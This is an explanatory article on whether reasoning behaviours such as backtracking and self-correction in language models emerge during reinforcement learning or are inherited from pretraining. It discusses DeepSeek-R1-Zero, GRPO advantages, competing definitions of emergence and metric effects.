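# Planning, self-correction and backtracking in language models: emergent, or present in pretraining and reinforced by fine-tuning?

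## How language models are trained, and what is in dispute

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. In the chain of thought, the models plan, check results, identify mistakes and go back to try something else. Researchers disagree about where these behaviours come from.

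The disagreement goes back to two releases. OpenAI announced its model o1 on 12 September 2024 and said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, had taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when the current one fails. OpenAI kept the model's raw chains of thought hidden, so outsiders had little to test this account against. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, R1 and R1-Zero, and described how it had made them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1-Zero had developed reflection and verification during reinforcement learning, with no worked examples to imitate. By March 2025 Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable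 Self-Improving Reasoners*, had found the same kinds of behaviour in a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, before any reinforcement learning.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each position in a document, the network predicts the next token, and training then changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. Every token therefore provides a training signal, and the network learns purely by imitation. If a forum post contains the words "no, that can't be right, let me redo this", the network learns to predict those words in similar contexts. DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting model, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the company did not intentionally add synthetic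 text, but some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and the mathematics and code in the corpus exposed the network to a good deal of written-out reasoning.

Many developers now add mid-training, a late stage that uses the same next-token signal as pretraining on a smaller, selected body of text. Since 2025, this text has often included synthetic reasoning traces, which are chains of thought written by another model. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" across saved copies of the open model OLMo-3, whose mid-training data included such traces. The word was nearly absent after pretraining and common after mid-training. A "base model" is one that has not been fine-tuned, whether or not it has been through mid-training. So if a base model backtracks, it may have learned to do so from ordinary web text alone or from reasoning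 traces that its developer added.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects questions with example responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses token by token. The training signal has the same form as before, but the text now shows how the model should answer. A model trained on thousands of responses containing "wait, let me check" will write that phrase too. Guo and colleagues left this stage out for R1-Zero because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would narrow what the model tried. R1 did go through SFT, on thousands of conversational chains of thought before its first round of reinforcement learning and on a larger set afterwards. The argument about origins therefore focuses on R1-Zero, although R1 is more famous.

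In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model gets questions but no solutions to copy. It writes its own attempts, and a program checks the results, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one or by running code against test cases. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise contrasts SFT's expert demonstrations with RL's feedback on the model's own exploration. An answer may run to thousands of tokens but receives only a single score, which doesn't show which steps helped. Researchers call this stage "zero RL" when they apply it directly to a base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

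### Planning, self-correction and backtracking

A school problem asks for the side lengths of a rectangle with a perimeter of 26 cm and an area of 40 cm². A reasoning model might write something like this invented solution.

> I'll first find the sum of the two side lengths, then look for a pair with that sum and a product of 40. The perimeter is 26, so the two lengths add up to 26. Wait, the perimeter counts each length twice, so they add up to 13. I'll try 4 and 10, since 4 × 10 = 40. They add up to 14, so that pair doesn't work. I'll go back and try another pair with a product of 40. 5 × 8 is also 40, and 5 + 8 = 13, so the sides are 5 cm and 8 cm.

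Planning is choosing later steps before producing earlier ones, and the first sentence of the solution states such a plan. A network can also plan internally without writing the plan down. Self-correction is finding and repairing an error in one's own earlier output. The sum of 26 was a mistake, and the sentence that begins with "Wait" corrects it. Researchers would call this self-correction intrinsic because nobody had pointed out the mistake. Backtracking is dropping the current line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point to try another. The pair 4 and 10 was reasonable to try, but it did not work, so the solution returns to the list of products.

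Studies differ in how they identify behaviors such as backtracking and verification in a model's text. Gandhi and colleagues define backtracking as explicitly revising an approach after an error comes to light. They look for passages that contradict and replace an earlier step, so the repair of the 26 would count. They classify the sum 4 + 10 = 14 as "verification", which means checking intermediate results, and would classify the opening sentence as "subgoal setting". Kou and colleagues instead measure how often "wait" occurs per thousand tokens. Anyone can repeat this count exactly, but a model can write "wait" without then checking or revising anything. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) uses "functional verification" only for changing an answer when it is wrong and keeping it when it is right, and reports that models can write "Let me recheck" after SFT without doing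 either reliably. Two studies may therefore disagree about when self-correction appears because one counted phrases and the other counted repaired answers.

### How reinforcement learning changes the model

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The "policy" is the model, seen as a set of probabilities over possible answers. The company had introduced the method in an earlier project, DeepSeekMath, as a cheaper variant of a standard algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO does without the second network and compares the model's answers with one another:

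1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, with some randomness so that they differ. Guo and colleagues used groups of 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each answer, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, more strongly the larger the advantage.

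The cycle then repeats with new questions and the updated model. (R1-Zero also earned a format reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The arithmetic below leaves that out.)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The group mean is 4/16 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The four positive advantages add up to about 6.9 and the twelve negative ones to about −6.9, so they cancel. The exact values depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for group-based estimates generally. Dividing by 15 instead of 16 when computing the variance gives +1.68 and −0.56.

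In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) expresses the advantage of a correct answer as √((1 − p)/p) and that of a wrong answer as −√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Training therefore strongly reinforces rare successes and strongly discourages rare failures.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
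|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

In the top and bottom rows, all rewards are equal, so every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Two mechanisms limit each update. Clipping removes the incentive to move an answer's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still move far from its starting point.

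This procedure doesn't refer to planning or backtracking. It assigns one advantage to the whole answer, so a useful "wait" becomes more or less likely together with the unhelpful sentences around it. A behaviour should become more common if correct answers contain it more often than incorrect ones do. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers above contain backtracking. If all four correct answers are among those eight, the eight advantages add up to 4 × 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about +4.6, and backtracking should become more common. If only two of the correct answers are among them, the sum is 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero up to rounding. The backtracking answers are then correct as often as the rest, so this group should not make backtracking more common.

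If none of the 16 sampled answers backtracks, backtracking cannot earn a reward, however useful it would have been. Gandhi and colleagues build their argument on this point, writing that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories". Mroueh gives it a mathematical form. In his idealised version of GRPO, the new probability of an answer is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that is larger for correct answers than for wrong ones, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. An answer with zero probability under the reference model therefore still has zero probability after the update.

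It is unclear how much this rules out. A language model almost never gives a sequence of tokens a probability of exactly zero, and training runs draw a great many samples. R1-Zero's run had 10,400 steps of 512 answers, or about 5.3 million answers, so a behaviour that showed up in one answer in 10,000 would have appeared about 530 times even if training had never made it more common. Mroueh's result also assumes that the probabilities for each question can change independently. In a real network the same weights produce the answers to all questions, so an update on one problem changes what the model writes on others, including problems where no sample had contained the behaviour. The argument does establish that the first instances of a behaviour must come from what the model could already write, however rarely. Much of the dispute is over whether an increase from one answer in 10,000 to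 one in two counts as something new.

### Four positions

The oldest position links such abilities to model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example was multi-step reasoning, where prompting a model to write intermediate steps worked better than asking for the answer directly only at roughly 100 billion parameters or more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives multi-step reasoning as an example of an emergent ability, alongside the objection that the sudden jumps come from the choice of metric. Wei and colleagues wrote before reasoning models existed and did not measure backtracking, so applying their view to backtracking goes beyond what they tested.

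Guo and colleagues argue that the behaviours appear during reinforcement learning without being taught. DeepSeek rewarded correct results, did not constrain the content of the reasoning, and saw reflection and the exploration of alternatives increase. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the same argument from a zero-RL run on a trillion-parameter model. *Ring-Zero* reports that self-verification and parallel lines of reasoning developed spontaneously, without human-annotated data.

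A third view is that models learn these behaviours from data they see before reinforcement learning (RL), and that RL then makes the behaviours more frequent. Gandhi and colleagues argue for this view by comparing two base models of similar size. One already verified its work and backtracked before RL, and it improved far more than the other from the same RL training. Kou and colleagues provide supporting evidence from the use of the word "wait". They studied 18 zero-RL runs on base models whose outputs lacked the word. It stayed nearly absent in 17 of them, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across all 18. Accuracy can therefore rise without more use of "wait", but this result doesn't show whether the models had learned to check themselves without using the word.

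The fourth position is that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills they already have in new ways. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual string transformations and then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of them. The model learned to carry out combinations it had never seen, including some longer than any in the reinforcement learning data. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result in an artificial symbol-rewriting task whose pretraining distribution is fully known.

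These positions partly overlap. Guo and colleagues credit pretrained models with substantial potential for complex reasoning, and Tang and colleagues describe a first phase of "discovery" that unlocks dormant pathways, followed by a long phase of "sharpening". The positions differ more clearly in their predictions. If the data supply the behaviours, a base model that lacks them should gain little from reinforcement learning (RL) until someone adds them to its training text. If RL builds new combinations, a trained model should solve problems that its base model misses even with a very large number of attempts. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that developers should put additional computing power into pretraining if RL mostly sharpens existing reasoning, and into RL if it can discover new reasoning.

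## What "emergent" means in this dispute

Researchers use different tests to decide whether a reasoning behaviour is emergent. Wei and colleagues compare small models with large ones, while Guo and colleagues compare one model before and after reinforcement learning. Others compare ordinary prompting with special prompting, or look for a new kind of organisation inside the network. Most of these claims of emergence can be true even if the behaviour was already in the model's pretraining data.

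### Definitions in use

The definition of emergence based on model size draws on "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and on the idea that quantitative changes in a system can produce qualitative changes in behaviour. In three-digit addition, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted such abilities.

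This definition does not specify where an ability comes from, since a large model may learn something from its training text that a small model could not. Wei and colleagues note that the tasks were "not explicitly included in pre-training", but they also expect that some tasks far outside even a very large training set may never emerge. Nor do they treat size as decisive. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, and Wei and colleagues name better training data as one possible reason.

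Guo and colleagues use "emergent" for behaviour that developed during reinforcement learning without being explicitly taught. Such behaviour could still originate in pretraining, because the pretraining data can contain many demonstrations of it even if the reinforcement learning stage provides none. The two accounts conflict only if "not taught" also means that the behaviour was absent from all earlier training data.

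*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025) calls a behaviour emergent if the model does not show it in its regular chain of thought without special prompting. This definition allows an emergent behaviour to appear in the pretraining data, and the paper says that backtracking and self-correction are "implicitly present" there, though less frequent than plain step-by-step reasoning.

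Their experiments also show how much depends on the starting model. They measured search by response length. When they rewarded only correct answers, responses grew longer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems, but not in the same model on coding problems or in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths. When they added a small reward for longer answers, backtracking and verification appeared across model families and in both domains. The added reward did not specifically target backtracking, but it favoured any habit that lengthens an answer. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison starts at a later point in training than DeepSeek's.

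Some researchers contrast emergence with elicitation. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a debate in which emergence means that reinforcement learning combines elementary reasoning skills, which can come from pretraining, into a capability the base model lacked.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning appears to build some reasoning behaviours from scratch. The evidence comes from 13 features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to particular kinds of text. Scores of how strongly these features were connected with reasoning were indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. However, features that were present at first but too weak to detect would produce the same scores.

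The strictest definition comes from complexity science. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word for cases where a system acquires a new organisation that permits a simpler description. Fluid dynamics is their standard example. It predicts how a fluid moves from bulk properties such as pressure and mass, without following each molecule. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

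- **Scaling:** adding components produces a new organisation.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, into an organisation that needs a new description.
- **Compression:** the system uses compact internal representations.
- **Novel bases:** it finds a new internal "alphabet" for regularities.
- **Generalisation:** what it acquires on one task works on others.

A sudden jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last control loop is in place, so its performance jumps even though nothing has emerged.

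Krakauer and colleagues also separate "knowledge-out" systems, where complex structure arises from simple parts, from "knowledge-in" systems, which extract structure from a complex environment. Language models are knowledge-in systems. They can still show emergence, but Krakauer and colleagues would hardly apply the word to behaviour that extensive training has in effect programmed. Counting how often a model writes "wait" could not meet their standard. A researcher would need to find something like a compact internal signal that a line of reasoning has failed, and show that it predicts backtracking across many kinds of problem. A model could build such a signal from examples in its pretraining data. If the model had only memorised the contexts in which people write "wait", Krakauer and colleagues would call that learning rather than emergence.

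### Sharp jumps and the choice of metric

Most researchers use the word more loosely. Krakauer and colleagues note that most of the roughly 100 papers in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with a discontinuous rise in performance as models or datasets grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the researcher's choice of metric can create such a rise.

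Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact match over 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
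| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, exact match rises from 0.11 to 0.60, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. The formula assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, but it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size, but the jump disappeared when they counted how many token edits separated each answer from the correct one. With a larger test set, even the smallest models scored above chance, so they had seemed incapable partly because the test had too few questions. The researchers then examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics,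 exact match and a multiple-choice grade. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by giving credit only when a model classified several images correctly in a row. They conclude that some reported emergent abilities come from how the results were analyzed, but they don't rule out that language models can have emergent abilities.

For reasoning models, the objection applies most directly to final-answer accuracy, since a long solution needs many correct steps. It applies less to the share of answers that contain backtracking, which is already a graded measure. But a small sample can still miss rare backtracking. If a model backtracks in one answer out of 1,000, a sample of 200 answers will contain no backtracking about 82% of the time, and a researcher may report that the model cannot do it.

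Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, they gave the correct answers steadily higher probability while accuracy stayed near chance. They still thought the metric didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. Under this score, LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

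### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, dispute that reading of the Brier score. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on a fixed corpus and plotted test performance against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token on average. Models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of size.

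On eight of the 12 test sets, performance improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval and the GSM8K school maths problems in English and Chinese, it stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining loss lack and models with lower loss have.

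A smoothly improving Brier score can hide the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing. A model that is only guessing on a four-option question can give every option a probability of 0.25, which yields a score of (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75. A confidently wrong model scores worse, so its score can improve smoothly towards 0.75 as its confidence in wrong answers falls, even if it still does no better than guessing. Du and colleagues saw the score improve while the models' loss was still above the threshold, but it did not beat guessing until the loss fell below it. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold.

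Du and colleagues made this check only on MMLU and C-Eval. They scored exact matches on GSM8K, where the models wrote out their reasoning, so their reply is weakest on the test most relevant to planning and self-correction. The value of 2.2 also depends on their corpus and on how they split text into tokens. Because they kept the corpus fixed, the experiment cannot show which documents an ability came from. The account fits an origin in pretraining well, since a lower loss means the model has learned more of the patterns in its text.

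Two later studies offer other evidence for sharp changes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. On an addition task that tests generalisation to other lengths, the results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous metric, so whether a model of a given design acquires an ability can depend on chance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Neither addition nor word statistics is a close proxy for a model's ability to notice its own mistakes.

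OpenAI has recently revived the loss account. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare base models by perplexity, another form of the loss. He puts GPT-4's log-perplexity at about 0.91, writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figures cover 13 models and are measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, so they cannot be compared with Du and colleagues' figure of 2.2. OpenAI also introduced reinforcement learning for reasoning during these years, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the loss.

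### How gradual amplification can look sudden

The multiplication behind the metric objection also applies to reinforcement learning, but *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. If a model gets each of five steps right with probability 0.3, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the result is about 0.168. The paper treats a problem as out of reach if the success rate is below 0.023, roughly the highest rate compatible with 128 failures in 128 attempts, and as solvable if the rate is at least 0.125. In this example the success rate rises from below the first threshold to above the second, and the paper calls this a genuinely new capability, although training has only improved steps that the model could already perform.

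They tested the idea in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, training models on single operations and testing them on chains of two to five. The product of the step accuracies predicted success on the chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Schaeffer and colleagues would not call this emergence, because accuracy on the steps improves steadily. The disagreement is over whether "ability" refers to the steps or to the complete solution. The untrained model in the example also has a success rate of 0.0024, not zero, so with 1,000 attempts instead of 128 it would solve the problem at least once 91% of the time.

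The frequency of a behaviour can also seem to rise suddenly when nothing new has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that backtracking helps and each step of reinforcement learning multiplies its odds (the share of answers with backtracking divided by the share without it) by exp(0.02), or about 1.02. Mroueh's idealised update has a similar form, but the constant factor is a further simplification. If 1% of answers contain backtracking at the start, the odds are 1 to 99, and they reach 1 to 1 after ln(99) / 0.02 steps, or about 230.

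| Training step | Share of answers, starting from 1% | Share of answers, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 7% | 0.0007% |
| 230 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 300 | 80% | 0.04% |
| 460 | 99% | 1% |
| 690 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The shares follow an S-shaped curve, even though the rule is the same at every step. One step adds about 0.02 percentage points when the share is 1%, and 0.5 points, or 25 times as much, when it is 50%. Plotted as log-odds, the curve would be a straight line. The sudden increase in "wait" that Guo and colleagues describe as an "aha moment" could therefore come from steady amplification, so its suddenness alone cannot show that the behaviour was new.

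The right-hand column is based on the assumption that every step provides some signal, but training can rarely reward a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers. At 512 answers per step, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the behaviour would appear about once in 2,000 steps. If its frequency stayed the same, there would be a 70% chance that it would not appear at all in the first 690 steps. Even when it did appear, the answer might be wrong. Amplification might therefore never start, unless updates on other answers happened to make the behaviour more common.

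*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) similarly concludes from a theoretical analysis that reinforcement learning can take prohibitively long to make the most successful reasoning pattern common if the base model very rarely chooses it. A base model that backtracks in 1% of its answers will show no backtracking in about 60% of tests that sample 50 answers, and one that backtracks in one answer in a million will almost never show any. Researchers could therefore classify both models as lacking backtracking, even though reinforcement learning would probably affect them very differently.

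Sharp jumps can also come from the choice of training problems. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a small network with a perfect version of the single-step operation built in, so reinforcement learning only had to teach it to chain steps. When the problems ranged evenly from short to long, progress was smooth, because success on one length made the next one learnable. When there were large gaps between the lengths, the reward stayed flat for a long time and then rose abruptly. They found the same contrast when they trained models to multiply numbers with different mixtures of digit lengths, and some of the models with large gaps never got past the plateau. Huang and colleagues note that researchers have called such jumps "aha moments". In this case, the small network was learning to combine steps it could already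 perform individually.

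## What changes during reinforcement learning: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and later training runs

Much of the case for emergence during reinforcement learning rests on DeepSeek's record of how R1-Zero changed over 10,400 training steps. The record contains accuracy scores, answer lengths, word counts and one quoted passage in which the model interrupts itself. Other groups have since trained smaller models similarly and examined their answers more closely.

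### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The prompt asked the model to think first and then answer, with each part in its own tags. Guo and colleagues specified only this format so that they could watch the reasoning develop without suggesting a strategy.

During the run, R1-Zero's pass@1 accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. Human competitors average about 38%. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, R1-Zero soon solved 90% to 95% of the problems in the three easiest levels and stayed in that range. Its accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

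To track reflection, Guo and colleagues asked three experts for words that signal it and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The total count of these words rose gradually to five to seven times its starting level, though the count of "wait" followed a different pattern.

| Stage of training | Use of "wait" | Maximum answer length |
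|---|---|---|
| Early steps | nearly absent | 32,768 tokens |
| Steps 4,000 to 7,000 | occasional | 32,768 tokens |
| After step 8,000 | large spikes | 65,536 tokens from step 8,200 |

R1-Zero had therefore mastered the easier MATH problems before it regularly used "wait". The early gains cannot have depended on that word, although other forms of checking may have contributed.

The spikes in "wait" also came at about the time when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. The main text of the Nature paper attributes the growth in thinking time purely to the model's own adaptation, but the methods section reports that the new limit caused both accuracy and answer length to jump at step 8,200. Under the old limit, if the model was still checking its work at token 32,768, the answer was cut off before it reached a result and earned no reward for accuracy. Doubling the limit removed that penalty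 and so would have favoured long, reflective answers. The change cannot explain the first uses of "wait", which came some thousands of steps earlier, but it may explain much of the later surge.

The rise in the word counts may also partly reflect longer answers. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the supplement does not mention any correction for length. If a model used ten of the listed words per 1,000 tokens throughout training, and its answers grew from 1,000 to 6,000 tokens, the count per answer would rise from 10 to 60. The model would still be doing more checking on each problem, but it would be no more inclined to check at any given point. The list also includes "but" and "however", which appear in all kinds of prose. The scale of DeepSeek's plot for the whole list runs to 14,000, while the scale for "wait" runs to 1,400, so most of the counted words were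 probably not "wait".

Answers can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to reflection. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that lengthens answers during training, especially wrong ones. Common implementations divide each answer's training signal by its number of tokens. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a signal of −0.00058 per token, and one of 10,000 tokens only −0.000058. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. The formula in the Nature paper does not include this division, so it is uncertain whether the bias affected R1-Zero.

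### The "aha moment" passage

Guo and colleagues illustrate the change with an answer from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and obtains x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After some omitted lines, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", followed by a plan to re-evaluate the solution step by step. It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides again.

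The published lines before the interruption contain no mistake for the model to repair, though the omitted lines may. The left side factors into (x² − x − a)(x² + x + 1 − a), and only one root, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, satisfies the original equation. The new attempt starts with the same step as the old one, and the passage ends before the model tries a different method or reaches an answer. The example shows a model interrupting itself and starting again without a human prompting it to, but it does not show that the interruption helped.

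R1-Zero's passage should also be distinguished from the chatty style of R1, the model most people have used, because that style comes partly from human annotators. For R1's first round of supervised fine-tuning, annotators rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational voice. DeepSeek then gave their versions as examples to a language model, which rewrote more of the reasoning, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person, while R1 often writes "I". According to the supplement, R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

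### What the base model had already seen

DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data already included web pages with written-out reasoning and answers from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that the exposure to reasoning enabled the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out and improve the good ones. This is close to the view that reinforcement learning amplifies what pretraining supplied, although the main paper describes the same behaviours as developing autonomously. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base shows "aha moments" before any reinforcement learning.

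The more serious suspicion in early 2025 was that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's reasoning models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company denied this to the paper's referees. The dates partly support the denial. The supplement gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff, two months before OpenAI announced o1, and OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought. The OpenAI answers in the pretraining data would then have come from earlier models that did not produce long chains of thought. Those models still wrote ordinary worked solutions, which can contain checks or corrections.

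DeepSeek has not released the data, so outsiders cannot count such passages. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a published commentary that criticizes the Nature paper's disclosure of training data as opaque and raises doubts about whether others could reproduce the work.

### The Qwen2-Math-7B control

DeepSeek also ran an experiment to address the suspicion of copying. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 steps, DeepSeek compared the result with the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions and with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

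| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | not reported |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The base model's release date rules out copied o1 traces as the source of the improvement. Memorised test questions are also unlikely to explain the 2025 result, because that exam took place after the base model's release and DeepSeek drew its maths training questions from competitions held before 2023.

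But the August 2024 date does not rule out other possible sources of reflection. People had been correcting themselves in forum posts and worked solutions long before then, and language models had been writing synthetic maths solutions for years. The supplement does not report how much of either was in Qwen2-Math-7B's training data. The control therefore does not test whether reflection came from pretraining data in general.

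The control also did not measure reflection. The supplement reports only accuracy, with no word counts, sample answers or rate of self-correction from before or after training. Guo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model can "autonomously develop advanced reasoning strategies". Accuracy could have risen because the model made fewer slips in ordinary step-by-step solutions. This is a real possibility, because in most of Kou and colleagues' 18 runs accuracy rose while "wait" stayed rare. The table also lacks a score for the untrained base model, so it shows that this training produced a better AIME solver than Alibaba's own tuning did, but not how much the reinforcement learning added.

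### Runs that failed

DeepSeek first tried zero RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues report that both "consistently failed" to improve meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves and could not use the extra text to reason more accurately. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and it advises other researchers to start with large models.

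These failures are evidence that reward alone is not enough to produce useful reflection. The models received the same kind of reward and wrote longer answers, but the added text was repetitive. Whether extra text is useful must also depend on the starting model.

DeepSeek attributes the failure of its 7-billion-parameter model to a lack of capacity, but the Qwen2-Math-7B run in the same supplement fits this explanation poorly. Qwen2-Math-7B is about the same size, yet it scored 22.3%. The most obvious difference is that Alibaba built Qwen2-Math for mathematics, which suggests that earlier training can partly make up for small size. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek does not name the model that failed and may have changed other settings between the runs.

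A third result in the supplement also shows how much the starting point matters. DeepSeek trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same base model on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning, it scored 72.6%. A model of this size could therefore learn to reason much better by imitating a larger model than it did through its own reinforcement learning.

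### The referees' comments

Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought such training was probably unnecessary, because other laboratories had since obtained strong results with DeepSeek's method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Both were judging whether DeepSeek had copied a competitor and whether pure reinforcement learning can produce high scores. Their comments do not rule out that the base model had learned to reflect from ordinary web text.

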